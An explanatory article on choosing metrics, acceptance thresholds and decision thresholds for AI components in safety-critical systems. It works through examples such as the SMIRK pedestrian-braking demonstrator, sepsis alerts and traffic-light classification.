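# Choosing performance metrics and pass/fail criteria for AI components in safety-critical systems

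## What a metric has to show about safety

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes and radiation therapy machines, are those whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers increasingly build these systems with AI components. An AI component is a model that learns its behaviour from examples, together with the processing before and after it. Developers usually judge it by a performance metric, a number they compute from the component's outputs and the correct answers, such as the share of images it labels correctly. The system's safety depends on how often the component makes the particular errors that can lead to harm, and a component can make these errors too often even if it scores well on the metric.

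### The component and the system around it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source system in which a camera model reports obstacles to a braking controller. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues say nobody should use it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brake manager sends its signal only if the detection passes these checks.

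The AI component here consists of the two networks, the rules and the software that joins them. The radar logic, the brake manager and the car make up the system around it. The boundary matters because whether an error in the component becomes dangerous depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) divides a vision-based cruise control in the same way. It separates the learned estimator, which has no specification of how wrong it can be, from the rest of the system, which is a classical control system.

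Every figure about a component also applies only under its operating conditions, meaning the environments, users and inputs it is approved for. SMIRK's conditions are very narrow: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

In classification, a component outputs a category, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and in regression it outputs a number, such as the distance to an obstacle. Many components do both. SMIRK's detector draws a box around each object and labels what the box contains, and Borg and colleagues set requirements for both outputs. Within 80 m, the component must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% and place them within 50 cm of their true position.

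A classifier that looks for danger can fail to report a dangerous case (a miss, or false negative) or report a harmless case as dangerous (a false alarm, or false positive). A numerical estimate is nearly always slightly wrong, and it becomes a safety problem when the error is larger than the rest of the system can tolerate.

### Two traditions of evidence

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report by a US expert committee, attributes much of the difficulty to a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. The researchers mostly evaluate the model in isolation and report its accuracy on a benchmark, which the committee calls learner-centric evaluation. Safety engineers need application-centric evaluation, which examines the whole system in the environment where it will run. They start from a list of possible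 harms, write a specification for each part and collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. A learned component fits badly into that process because training examples take the place of its written specification. The committee found little in the research literature, the standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate such components once engineers have integrated them into a system.

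The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, with the error rate commonly expected of safety-critical systems, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. It concludes that machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

That conclusion is sound, but the comparison is loose. The 97% is a share of images. The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, and safety engineers usually state such rates per hour of operation. At ten images a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 images, so comparing the two figures requires a model of how image errors lead to system failures. The committee also addresses the problem at the system level, suggesting adding radar or lidar for when the camera fails, or having the component report its uncertainty so that the system can act more cautiously.

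### From harm to verdict

Connecting a component's score to safety takes a chain of decisions, which different people are qualified to make. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for making this connection, which SMIRK's developers followed. The table shows these decisions in order for the braking case.

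| Link | In the braking case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The car strikes a pedestrian, or needless braking causes a crash | Safety engineers |
| Hazard: a state of the system that can lead to harm | The system overlooks a pedestrian, or brakes for nothing | Safety engineers with domain experts |
| Tolerable rate for the system | How often either may happen | Regulators, companies, engineers and the public |
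| Requirement on the component | Identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds; reject input unlike the training data | Safety engineers |
| Safety indicator: a metric chosen because a change in it changes the risk of a named hazard | Miss rate within 50 m; false alarms per image within 80 m | Domain experts with model developers |
| Acceptance threshold: the value the indicator must reach | At most 7%; at most 0.1% | Domain experts with model developers |
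| Test | Images that played no part in training, then the whole system in the simulator | A verification team separate from the developers |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | The verification team for the component; an assessor or regulator for the system |

The tolerable rate is the hardest of these to settle. The National Academies committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service. Model developers have no special authority to set the rate. Hawkins and colleagues treat it as an input that domain experts or regulations must supply, and they suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, established standards, or the judgement of people who know the setting well.

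Safety engineers then divide the risk among the parts of the system, so what each component must achieve depends on the architecture. SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false alarms per image would allow one every 100 seconds if the network examined ten images a second throughout a drive. But the network runs only when the radar detects a likely imminent collision, so the same limit allows far fewer false alarms. A second sensor, or a clinician who checks each result, can also loosen the requirement on the component. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers who rely on a human check must account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

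Up to this point the requirement contains no metric. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component must identify pedestrians at a crossing "in their correct position" when the car is 50 m away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that each bounding box be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Nobody can measure risk directly from a model, so this step always replaces risk with something measurable, and somebody has to justify the replacement.

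That justification can be weak, as it is in SMIRK. Its 93% comes from an illustrative example in the York guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked by experiment that the figure worked for their system. They took their limits on misses and false alarms from ideas in earlier research. Nobody could have derived these numbers from SMIRK's top-level requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, because it contains no rate. That is forgivable in a demonstrator, but weak derivations appear elsewhere too. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticizes earlier work for using a statistical assumption with little justification to reach a permitted miss probability of 0.19 per image.

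A pass/fail decision depends on more than whether a measured value meets a threshold. The full rule, called the acceptance criterion, specifies the indicator, the acceptance threshold, the test conditions and the required confidence. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network that recognised 470 of 480 road-construction signs, or 98%. After allowing for the small test and for doubts about the model's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match reality), the institute conservatively estimates the rate at about 95%. If the acceptance threshold were 97%, the network would pass on the measured rate but fail on the conservative estimate.

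### Three mismatches between metric and goal

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about. A safety metric can fail as a proxy by counting the wrong errors, averaging over the wrong cases or measuring at the wrong level.

Accuracy is the metric that most often counts the wrong errors, because it weights all wrong labels equally. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car is in more danger if it reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph than if it reads it as 30 mph. A team can raise accuracy by correcting harmless confusions without reducing the dangerous ones.

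A good average can also conceal poor performance on a small group of cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Suppose the cases in a test set had the same mix, and a model detected 90% of the cases in men but only 45% of those in women. It would still detect 87% overall. Learning algorithms also traditionally minimise the average error, which sacrifices performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. The National Academies committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and measuring error rates within each, with much lower rates where the harm would be worse.

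Detector scores commonly count single images, but a pedestrian's safety depends on one car's whole approach, which spans many images. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 7% of images. If the misses are independent, it will miss him in five consecutive images, or half a second of SMIRK's video, in fewer than two of every million such sequences. If the misses cluster, say because the network consistently fails to detect him in an unusual coat, that rate can rise to nearly 7% with the same score per image.

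Borg and colleagues also require that, in 99% of runs of five images, the SMIRK component misses a pedestrian in at most one image. This is stricter than the 7% limit alone. A detector with independent misses at a rate of exactly 7% would fail, because about 4% of its runs would contain two or more misses.

### Why a safety indicator needs a usefulness requirement

Each safety indicator needs to be paired with a usefulness requirement that trivial solutions fail. A component that reports a pedestrian in every image has a miss rate of zero, but it makes the car brake all the time, so the car can't go anywhere. A language-model filter that blocks every request also misses no harmful ones. Hawkins and colleagues advise in their guidance that requirements should concentrate on removing sources of harm while keeping overall performance acceptable, since otherwise the system may be safe but will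 not be fit for purpose.

With brakes, the second requirement also protects people, because needless braking can kill. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe event, but one that the driver can still avert by braking. The driver has no chance to counteract needless braking.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, included a similar pair in its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which requires vehicles to avoid contact with pedestrians and vehicles ahead, and separately limits false activation. The rule is due to apply to new light vehicles from September 2029, though it was being challenged in court in early 2026 (Hulshof, 2026, *FMVSS 127*). *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking*, a US protocol, includes false-alarm tests. One places a steel trench plate in the middle of the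 lane, and another places parked vehicles in the lanes on either side. Any warning in these tests counts as a false positive. A system that avoided every test dummy by always braking would therefore fail the steel plate test.

For a pass/fail decision, it is better to set separate limits on misses and false alarms, and require the component to meet both, than to use a single combined score. In a combined score, a good value on one part may offset a bad value on another. Hawkins and colleagues warn that over-reliance on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a set of metrics partly because several are harder to game than one. A combined score is convenient for ranking systems. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, combines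 the quality of perception, the relevance of each object to a possible collision and the time taken to detect it, so that developers can easily compare systems across road scenarios and weather.

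## Metrics for classifiers and what each leaves out

A yes/no classifier can make two kinds of error, misses (false negatives, FN) and false alarms (false positives, FP). It can also be right in two ways. An alarm in a dangerous case is a hit (true positive, TP), and no alarm in a harmless case is a correct rejection (true negative, TN). Engineers call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix and compute most standard metrics from it.

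Suppose a test set contains 100,000 camera images, and 100 of them show a pedestrian in the car's path. A model detects 95% of the pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. This is its confusion matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous cases | 95 hits (TP) | 5 misses (FN) |
| 99,900 harmless cases | 999 false alarms (FP) | 98,901 correct rejections (TN) |

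Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

This model gets 98,996 images right, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A model that never raises an alarm gets all 99,900 harmless images right and misses all 100 pedestrians, for an accuracy of 99.9%. Choosing by accuracy would favor the second model, even though it detects no pedestrians. When danger is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless cases, so missing every pedestrian lowers the second model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

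### Rates for misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the model reports:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Recall is called sensitivity in medical research. The model in the table (the "sensitive model") has a recall of 95%, and the silent model has a recall of zero. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that raises an alarm on every image scores 100%.

Specificity is the share of harmless cases on which the model stays silent:

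specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. Even with a specificity of 99%, the sensitive model raises 999 false alarms in 100,000 images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces that many images in under three hours, so the model raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Specificity does not take misses into account, so the silent model scores 100%.

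Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A driver or nurse who hears an alarm can use it to judge how likely the danger is to be real. The sensitive model raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is 8.7%. Precision can also hide misses. A model that raises one correct alarm and misses the other 99 pedestrians has a precision of 100%.

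"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 91% here, or the share of harmless images that trigger an alarm, which is 1%. A requirement that uses the term therefore has to specify the denominator.

### Single scores that combine both errors

Developers who compare many models often want one number for each. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either of them is low:

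F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score measures how well the model finds dangerous cases without raising too many false alarms. The formula leaves out correct rejections, so thousands of easy harmless images cannot raise the score. The sensitive model scores 0.16 and the silent model scores zero.

But F1 can hide misses. Take a strict model that raises only 100 alarms, of which 50 are correct. It misses 50 pedestrians, ten times as many as the sensitive model, and its F1 is 0.50. The F-beta score is meant to deal with this by treating recall as β times as important as precision:

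F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, a common choice, the strict model still scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.32. The sensitive model scores higher only when β is above about 3.2, and few people could say in advance whether their application needs a β of 2 or 4.

Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, object that recall, precision and F1 come from information retrieval and put too little emphasis on wrong predictions. The objection is fair for F1 but overstated for recall, because the miss rate is 100% minus the recall.

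Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so both classes count equally. It shows that the silent model, which scores 50%, does no better than guessing. However, a model can score well and still raise many false alarms. The sensitive model scores 97% although 91% of its alarms are false.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the model's answers and the correct answers agree, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero is no better than chance:

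MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A model needs good recall, specificity and precision to get a high MCC. However, swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves the numerator unchanged, and the formula doesn't account for the greater harm of a miss. The strict model therefore gets a higher MCC than the sensitive one.

| Metric | Silent model | Sensitive model | Strict model |
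|---|---|---|---|
| Misses / false alarms | 100 / 0 | 5 / 999 | 50 / 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99% | 99.95% |
| Precision | undefined (no alarms) | 8.7% | 50% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 97% | 75% |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The combined scores disagree because each formula weights misses against false alarms differently, which the user may never notice. Accuracy counts a miss the same as a false alarm, while balanced accuracy, with these class sizes, counts a miss as much as 999 false alarms. The sensitive model has 45 fewer misses and 949 more false alarms than the strict model, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 21 times as harmful as a false alarm.

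Expected cost makes this rate explicit. Evaluators assign a cost to each type of error, multiply it by how often the error occurs, and add up the results. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, the totals for this test are 1,499 for the sensitive model, 5,050 for the strict one and 10,000 for the silent one. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical and biological images, describes expected cost as a generalisation of accuracy. Expected cost is only as reliable as the costs assigned, and like any combined score it cannot replace separate limits on misses and false alarms.

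### How rarity changes a score

Test sets often contain a larger share of dangerous cases than the component will meet in operation. If one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian, a team would need a million images to collect 1,000 pedestrians, so it is cheaper to add dangerous cases on purpose. This changes the prevalence, the share of all cases that are dangerous, and several metrics change with it even though the model stays the same. These are the sensitive model's scores at three prevalences:

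| Metric | 1 in 2 dangerous | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 99.0% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| MCC | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Recall is calculated only from the dangerous cases and specificity only from the harmless ones, so the mix of the two affects neither. Precision does depend on the mix, because it compares hits from the dangerous cases with false alarms from the harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless images, the model detects 950 of the dangerous ones, and its 1% false-alarm rate produces ten false alarms, so its precision is 99%. On the road, where there are 999 harmless images for each dangerous one, the same 1% rate produces far more false alarms than hits. A team that reported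 the precision from its enriched test set would lead drivers to expect almost no false alarms, but more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

A team that knows the real prevalence can correct for this:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

*Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a model that has 90% recall and 80% specificity. Its accuracy and MCC vary widely between datasets with different prevalence, while its balanced accuracy and expected cost stay the same. Expected cost stays the same only if evaluators set its weights to offset the differences in prevalence.

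The correction assumes that the added cases resemble those in operation. If the team adds staged pedestrians in bright clothing to its test set, the measured recall will be higher than recall in operation, and correcting for prevalence cannot fix this.

### Scores that cover every decision threshold

Most classifiers give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a decision threshold, which engineers can choose by weighing how serious missed cases and false alarms are. The metrics so far describe a model at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

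AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. Prevalence does not affect it.

AUROC is also an equally weighted average of recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In the pedestrian example, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 9,990 false alarms for at most 100 hits. If the car can tolerate a rate of at most 1%, then 99% of the range AUROC averages over comes from decision thresholds nobody would use.

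Ranking models by AUROC can put the wrong one first. Suppose a car can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 1% from its pedestrian detector. Model A's ROC curve rises in a straight line to 95% recall at that rate, then in another straight line to 100% recall at a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its AUROC is 0.97. Model B's curve, also made of straight lines, reaches only 40% recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 100% at 5%. Its AUROC is 0.98, yet at the 1% limit it misses 60 of every 100 pedestrians, while Model A misses five.

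Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only within a range that matters, such as false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%. Within that range the sensitive model has 47.5% of the possible area and the rival has 20%, which reverses the ranking. But somebody has to choose the range, and where two curves cross, a small change in it can change which model scores higher. Partial AUROC is also an average, so a model can do well over most of the range and badly at the one decision threshold the component will use.

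The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every decision threshold. The area under it, which developers usually estimate with a sum called average precision, measures the average share of alarms that are correct as recall rises from 0 to 1. Unlike AUROC, it falls sharply when dangerous cases are rare and false alarms are many. But its value depends on prevalence, so a model that guesses at random scores about 0.001 in the pedestrian example and 0.5 on a test set where half the cases are dangerous.

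This area can also hide misses, because it gives low recall the same weight as high recall. Suppose one model ranks half the pedestrians above every harmless image and scores the other half at random. Its area is about 0.50, but it raises some 80,000 false alarms to find 90 of the 100 pedestrians. Another model with 30% precision at every level of recall has an area of 0.30, but it can find all 100 with about 233 false alarms.

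Maier-Hein and colleagues always recommend a metric that covers many decision thresholds, with AUROC as the default, because a single cut-off may be arbitrary. They also warn that such metrics can overestimate how well the model will decide in practice, where somebody has to find a good decision rule. Their advice suits comparing models during development. A component that goes into a vehicle has one decision threshold, or a known set, so its pass/fail test should use the confusion matrix at each threshold.

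### Cases the model declines to classify

Gharib and Bondavalli propose adding a third answer to the confusion matrix. They set two decision thresholds so that a high score means "yes", a low score means "no" and anything between means "I do not know", in which case the system must not base a safety-critical decision on the output. They derive the thresholds from the hazard rate the system can tolerate. They measure the share of "I do not know" answers overall and separately for dangerous and harmless cases.

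The separate shares matter because a model can improve its other scores by declining the difficult cases. A model that gave no answer for 40 of the 100 pedestrians and 2,000 of the harmless images would decline only 2% of all cases but 40% of the dangerous ones. Gharib and Bondavalli treat the remaining misses and false alarms as too few to count, but a safety test would still have to count them. Their approach assumes that the two limits work well, and they had not yet tried the method on data.

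### Whether the stated probabilities are right

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a case that scored 80% would now score 40%. This is harmless if the system only compares the scores with a decision threshold that is halved too. It is a problem if a doctor reads the score as a patient's risk, or if a planner uses it to decide how hard to brake.

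If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out to be dangerous. Evaluators often check this with the expected calibration error. They group cases by score, find the gap between the mean score and the observed share of dangerous cases in each group, and average the gaps. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) show that even a simulated model with perfect calibration gets an error well above zero when the sample is small.

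Good calibration can also hide a complete failure to detect anything. A model that gives every image in the example a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, because 0.1% of the images do show a pedestrian, but it cannot tell which ones. The Brier score covers both problems by comparing each score with what actually happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the model's stated probability that a case is dangerous and y is 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a harmless one. A perfect score is 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

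The Brier score is hard to interpret when dangers are rare. The model that scores every image at 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.00100. If the sensitive model assigned each alarm its true probability of 8.7% and every other image its true probability of about 0.005%, its Brier score would be 0.00092, so finding 95 of 100 pedestrians would barely improve the score. If it instead assigned 100% to each alarm and 0% to every other image, its Brier score would be 0.010, ten times worse than the score of the model that detects nothing. The Brier score is useful for checking probabilities, but it is a poor guide to how many dangerous cases a model will miss.

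### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Evaluators can compute recall, precision or F1 for each class against all the others, and can combine results across classes in two ways. A micro average pools the counts of all classes before computing the metric, so large classes dominate. When each case has exactly one label, micro-averaged recall, precision and F1 all equal accuracy. A macro average takes the mean of the class scores, so each class counts equally, however rare it is.

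Suppose a model classifies 10,000 images of traffic lights, of which 4,900 are red, 4,900 green and 200 amber. It mistakes 10 red lights for green and 90 green lights for red, and misclassifies half the amber lights. Its micro-averaged recall is 98.0%, but its macro-averaged recall is only 82.7%, which reflects its poor recall on amber.

Neither average separates dangerous confusions from harmless ones. A car that reads red as green drives into crossing traffic, while one that reads green as red only stops when it could have gone. Suppose another model reads 90 red lights as green and 10 green lights as red, with the same results on amber. It has the same two averages as the safer model, although it makes nine times as many of the errors most likely to kill someone. Its recall for red is lower, at 98.2% against 99.8%, but recall would also fall if the model read red as amber, which is less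 dangerous. The safety indicator here should be the rate at which the model reads red lights as green.

Expected cost can also distinguish the two models. If reading red as green costs 100 and the reverse costs 1, the safer model's red-green errors cost 1,090 in total and the other model's cost 9,010. Reinke and colleagues give a medical example in which two models grade disease severity in three patients with equal accuracy, but one rates a severe case as much milder than it is. Only a metric that weights confusions differently, such as expected cost, penalises this dangerous error properly.

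### The Metrics Reloaded project

The Metrics Reloaded project aimed to help researchers choose metrics by reasoning rather than habit. Its researchers had earlier counted 97 different metrics in about 15 years of biomedical image-analysis competitions. In a later sample of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022, about a quarter of the organisers justified their metrics by common practice and more than half gave no justification (Reinke et al., 2025). The organisers of three competitions unknowingly ranked entrants on the same metric twice, under two names.

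Reinke and colleagues compiled the project's catalogue of pitfalls by surveying 62 experts in a Delphi process, in which a coordinating team revises its proposals after each round of answers until the panel agrees. They also invited contributions through a public draft and social media. They identified 37 sources of pitfalls and sorted them by whether people misunderstand the type of problem, choose an unsuitable metric, or apply a suitable metric badly. When they later searched the research literature for these pitfalls, they found only 68% of them.

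In tumour detection, evaluators can choose a metric for the wrong type of problem. If they calculate recall over voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D scan, a model can score almost 100% by marking the large tumours well while missing small ones, which can be just as important for the patient. Recall over whole tumours would reveal these misses. Evaluators can also apply a metric badly, for example by pooling all the images in a dataset when some patients have many more images than others, so that a few patients dominate the result.

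To turn the catalogue into advice, a panel that had grown to 73 experts wrote a set of questions about the problem. Maier-Hein and colleagues call the answers a problem fingerprint. They deliberately leave out how the model works or what its developers optimised in training, because the metric should follow from what users need. For a classifier that labels whole images, the answers lead to a choice in four steps:

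1. If some confusions are worse than others, the guide generally recommends expected cost. Otherwise accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC may do, depending mainly on the prevalence in the test set and in the target population.
2. If the model has a fixed decision rule, evaluators add a metric for each class, such as F-beta, because one score for all classes can hide a bad result on one of them.
3. They add a metric that covers many decision thresholds, usually AUROC.
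4. If people will rely on the scores as probabilities, they add a calibration metric.

For the pedestrian detector, a miss is worse than a false alarm, so the guide's first step leads to expected cost as the metric. In the second step, the evaluators look at the pedestrian class separately. A team following the guide would therefore not rely on accuracy alone, which ranked the silent model highest.

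Maier-Hein and colleagues advise against using a single metric because each metric leaves something out, and one alone usually doesn't cover everything a user needs. The metrics should come from different families so that one measures what another misses. Reporting both accuracy and error rate adds no information, since each is 100% minus the other.

The evidence for the guide is expert agreement, because there is no list of the correct metrics for each problem to test it against. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and relied on the panel's votes, public feedback and trials on example problems. All ten parts of the guide reached the required 75% agreement, and the median agreement with the detailed decision steps was 93%. The panel's support was strong, but 66% of its members had a technical background, only 7% had a clinical one, and most of the rest had a mixed one.

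The panel disagreed most about calibration. Some members doubted the value of separate calibration metrics, because people mistake a well-calibrated score for the individual patient's true risk. Several argued for only proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. The panel revised its calibration advice twice, and one member still disagreed.

The project's scope also limits its use to a safety engineer. The experts worked on biomedical images. Reinke and colleagues expect the pitfalls to apply more widely, but say that their severity may differ between applications and that the catalogue may be incomplete. The guide mainly covers metrics that compare a model's answers with reference labels. Maier-Hein and colleagues note that models with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on data from another source, such as a hospital with different scanners. The guide helps a team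 choose what to measure, but the team must decide what value is good enough. The guide also doesn't cover models that output a number instead of a category.

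## Setting the point at which an alarm is raised

A hospital's software may estimate that a patient has a 3% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software alerts a nurse only if the estimate reaches a set level, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also causes more false alarms. Staff can change the threshold without retraining the model, so two hospitals with the same model can have very different numbers of misses and false alarms.

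### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a case a probability p of being dangerous. A miss costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP, and correct answers cost nothing. Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the cost-based decision threshold, p*:

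p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The patient with a 3% risk should therefore trigger an alarm, even though 97 of every 100 such alarms will be false. A threshold of 50%, the default in much classification software, is best only if the two errors are equally bad.

Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. But a model can lose its calibration when it moves to a hospital where sepsis is rarer, and the alarm then no longer goes off at the intended risk. If the model's probabilities are twice the true ones, an alarm set at 1% goes off at a true risk of 0.5%. The hospital would then be treating a miss as 199 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the 99 times it intended.

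Some harm usually remains even when the system is correct. Early treatment of sepsis, for example, reduces the harm without removing it, so a correct alarm prevents only the difference in harm between late and early treatment. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, late treatment as 99 and early treatment as 49, a correct alarm prevents 50 units, and the probability threshold for raising an alarm rises to 1/51, or about 2%.

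Haimerl and Reich (2025) point out in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* that whether a miss in cancer screening causes harm depends on how the disease develops and on whether another test finds it in time. The expected harm from a miss, C_FN, is therefore the severity of the harm multiplied by the probability that it follows. If one missed case in ten leads to a harm rated at 1,000, C_FN is 100. A second test that found half of the missed cases would halve C_FN and roughly double the threshold.

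Many scores are not probabilities, so a team cannot apply p* to them directly. It can convert them into probabilities using local data, or it can try every decision threshold on a test set and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Haimerl and Reich use the second method and call this total the expected risk. The proportions of ill and healthy people used to calculate it have to match the population that will use the device. If a team picks the threshold on a test set where half the patients are ill, it gives misses far too much weight for a disease that affects one person in a thousand.

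Haimerl and Reich also calculated how much a wrong weighting increases the expected risk. They used artificial error curves for four classifiers, from good to poor, and found the best threshold when the miss rate and the false-alarm rate have equal weight. Then they kept that threshold but gave the miss rate ten times the weight. The expected risk was twice what the right threshold would have achieved for the good classifier, and almost three times for the poor one. When the weights differed by a factor of two or less, the increase stayed below 12%.

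The result for the poor classifier is less worrying than it looks, because with misses weighted ten times as heavily, its best threshold raises an alarm on about 96% of harmless cases, which makes it no better than a device that always raises one. The result for the good classifier is more useful. It suggests that a team can misjudge how heavily to weight misses by a factor of two without much damage, but not by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is also the size of one step in a typical risk matrix, the table in which makers of medical devices sort risks by probability and severity.

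Few researchers do this calculation. Haimerl and Reich examined 30 papers from 2021 to 2022 on yes/no classifiers in medicine, and only one included the costs of errors in its evaluation. The sample is small and covers a single year, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers that include these costs is still only 16%.

### Comparing a model with no model

A model can have the best possible threshold and still be worse than no model at all. Net benefit tests for this by counting hits and subtracting false alarms, each weighted by how much it matters compared with a miss:

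net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the decision threshold. The factor p/(1 − p) equals C_FP/C_FN, so at a threshold of 1% each false alarm cancels 1/99 of a hit. A policy of never raising an alarm has no hits and no false alarms, so its net benefit is zero. A policy of always raising one has a net benefit of

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

In the pedestrian example, with 100 pedestrians in 100,000 images, the sensitive model had 95 hits and 999 false alarms, and the strict model had 50 of each. The table gives each model's net benefit per 100,000 images, keeping its alarms fixed.

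| Policy | Miss 99 times as costly (p = 1%) | Miss 9 times as costly (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Always alarm | −909 | −11,000 |
| Sensitive model | 85 | −16 |
| Strict model | 49 | 44 |

At the first cost ratio, the sensitive model is worth as much as a detector that found 85 of the pedestrians with no false alarms. At the second, it is worse than having no detector, although its recall is still 95%. Net benefit ranks models exactly as expected cost does, but its zero point also shows whether a model is better than having no detector.

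When a model outputs probabilities, the number of hits and false alarms depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Evaluators therefore calculate net benefit at each threshold and plot the results as a decision curve, with lines for "always alarm" and "never alarm" on the same plot. The model is useful only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines.

If a component's threshold is fixed, using it is better than never raising an alarm when its precision is higher than p*. Using it is better than always raising an alarm when the share of dangerous cases among those it does not flag is lower than p*. A team needs only these two figures to work out for which cost ratios the component is worth using.

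### Disputes about the costs

Doctors, patients and hospital managers may disagree by a factor of ten about how heavily to weigh a death against an hour of a nurse's time. Haimerl and Reich acknowledge that weighing deaths and other critical harms against lesser burdens is one of the main difficulties of their method.

A team that sets an alarm threshold is using a cost ratio, even if it refuses to name one. A hospital that sets its alarm at a 5% risk is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Writing the ratio down at least lets others object to it. Experts can also agree on a model without agreeing on the exact ratio. If their estimates run from 50 to 500, they would all choose the sensitive pedestrian model over the strict one, because the break-even ratio is about 21. If their estimates run from 10 to 50, they would disagree about which model to choose, and someone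 with the authority to decide would have to do so.

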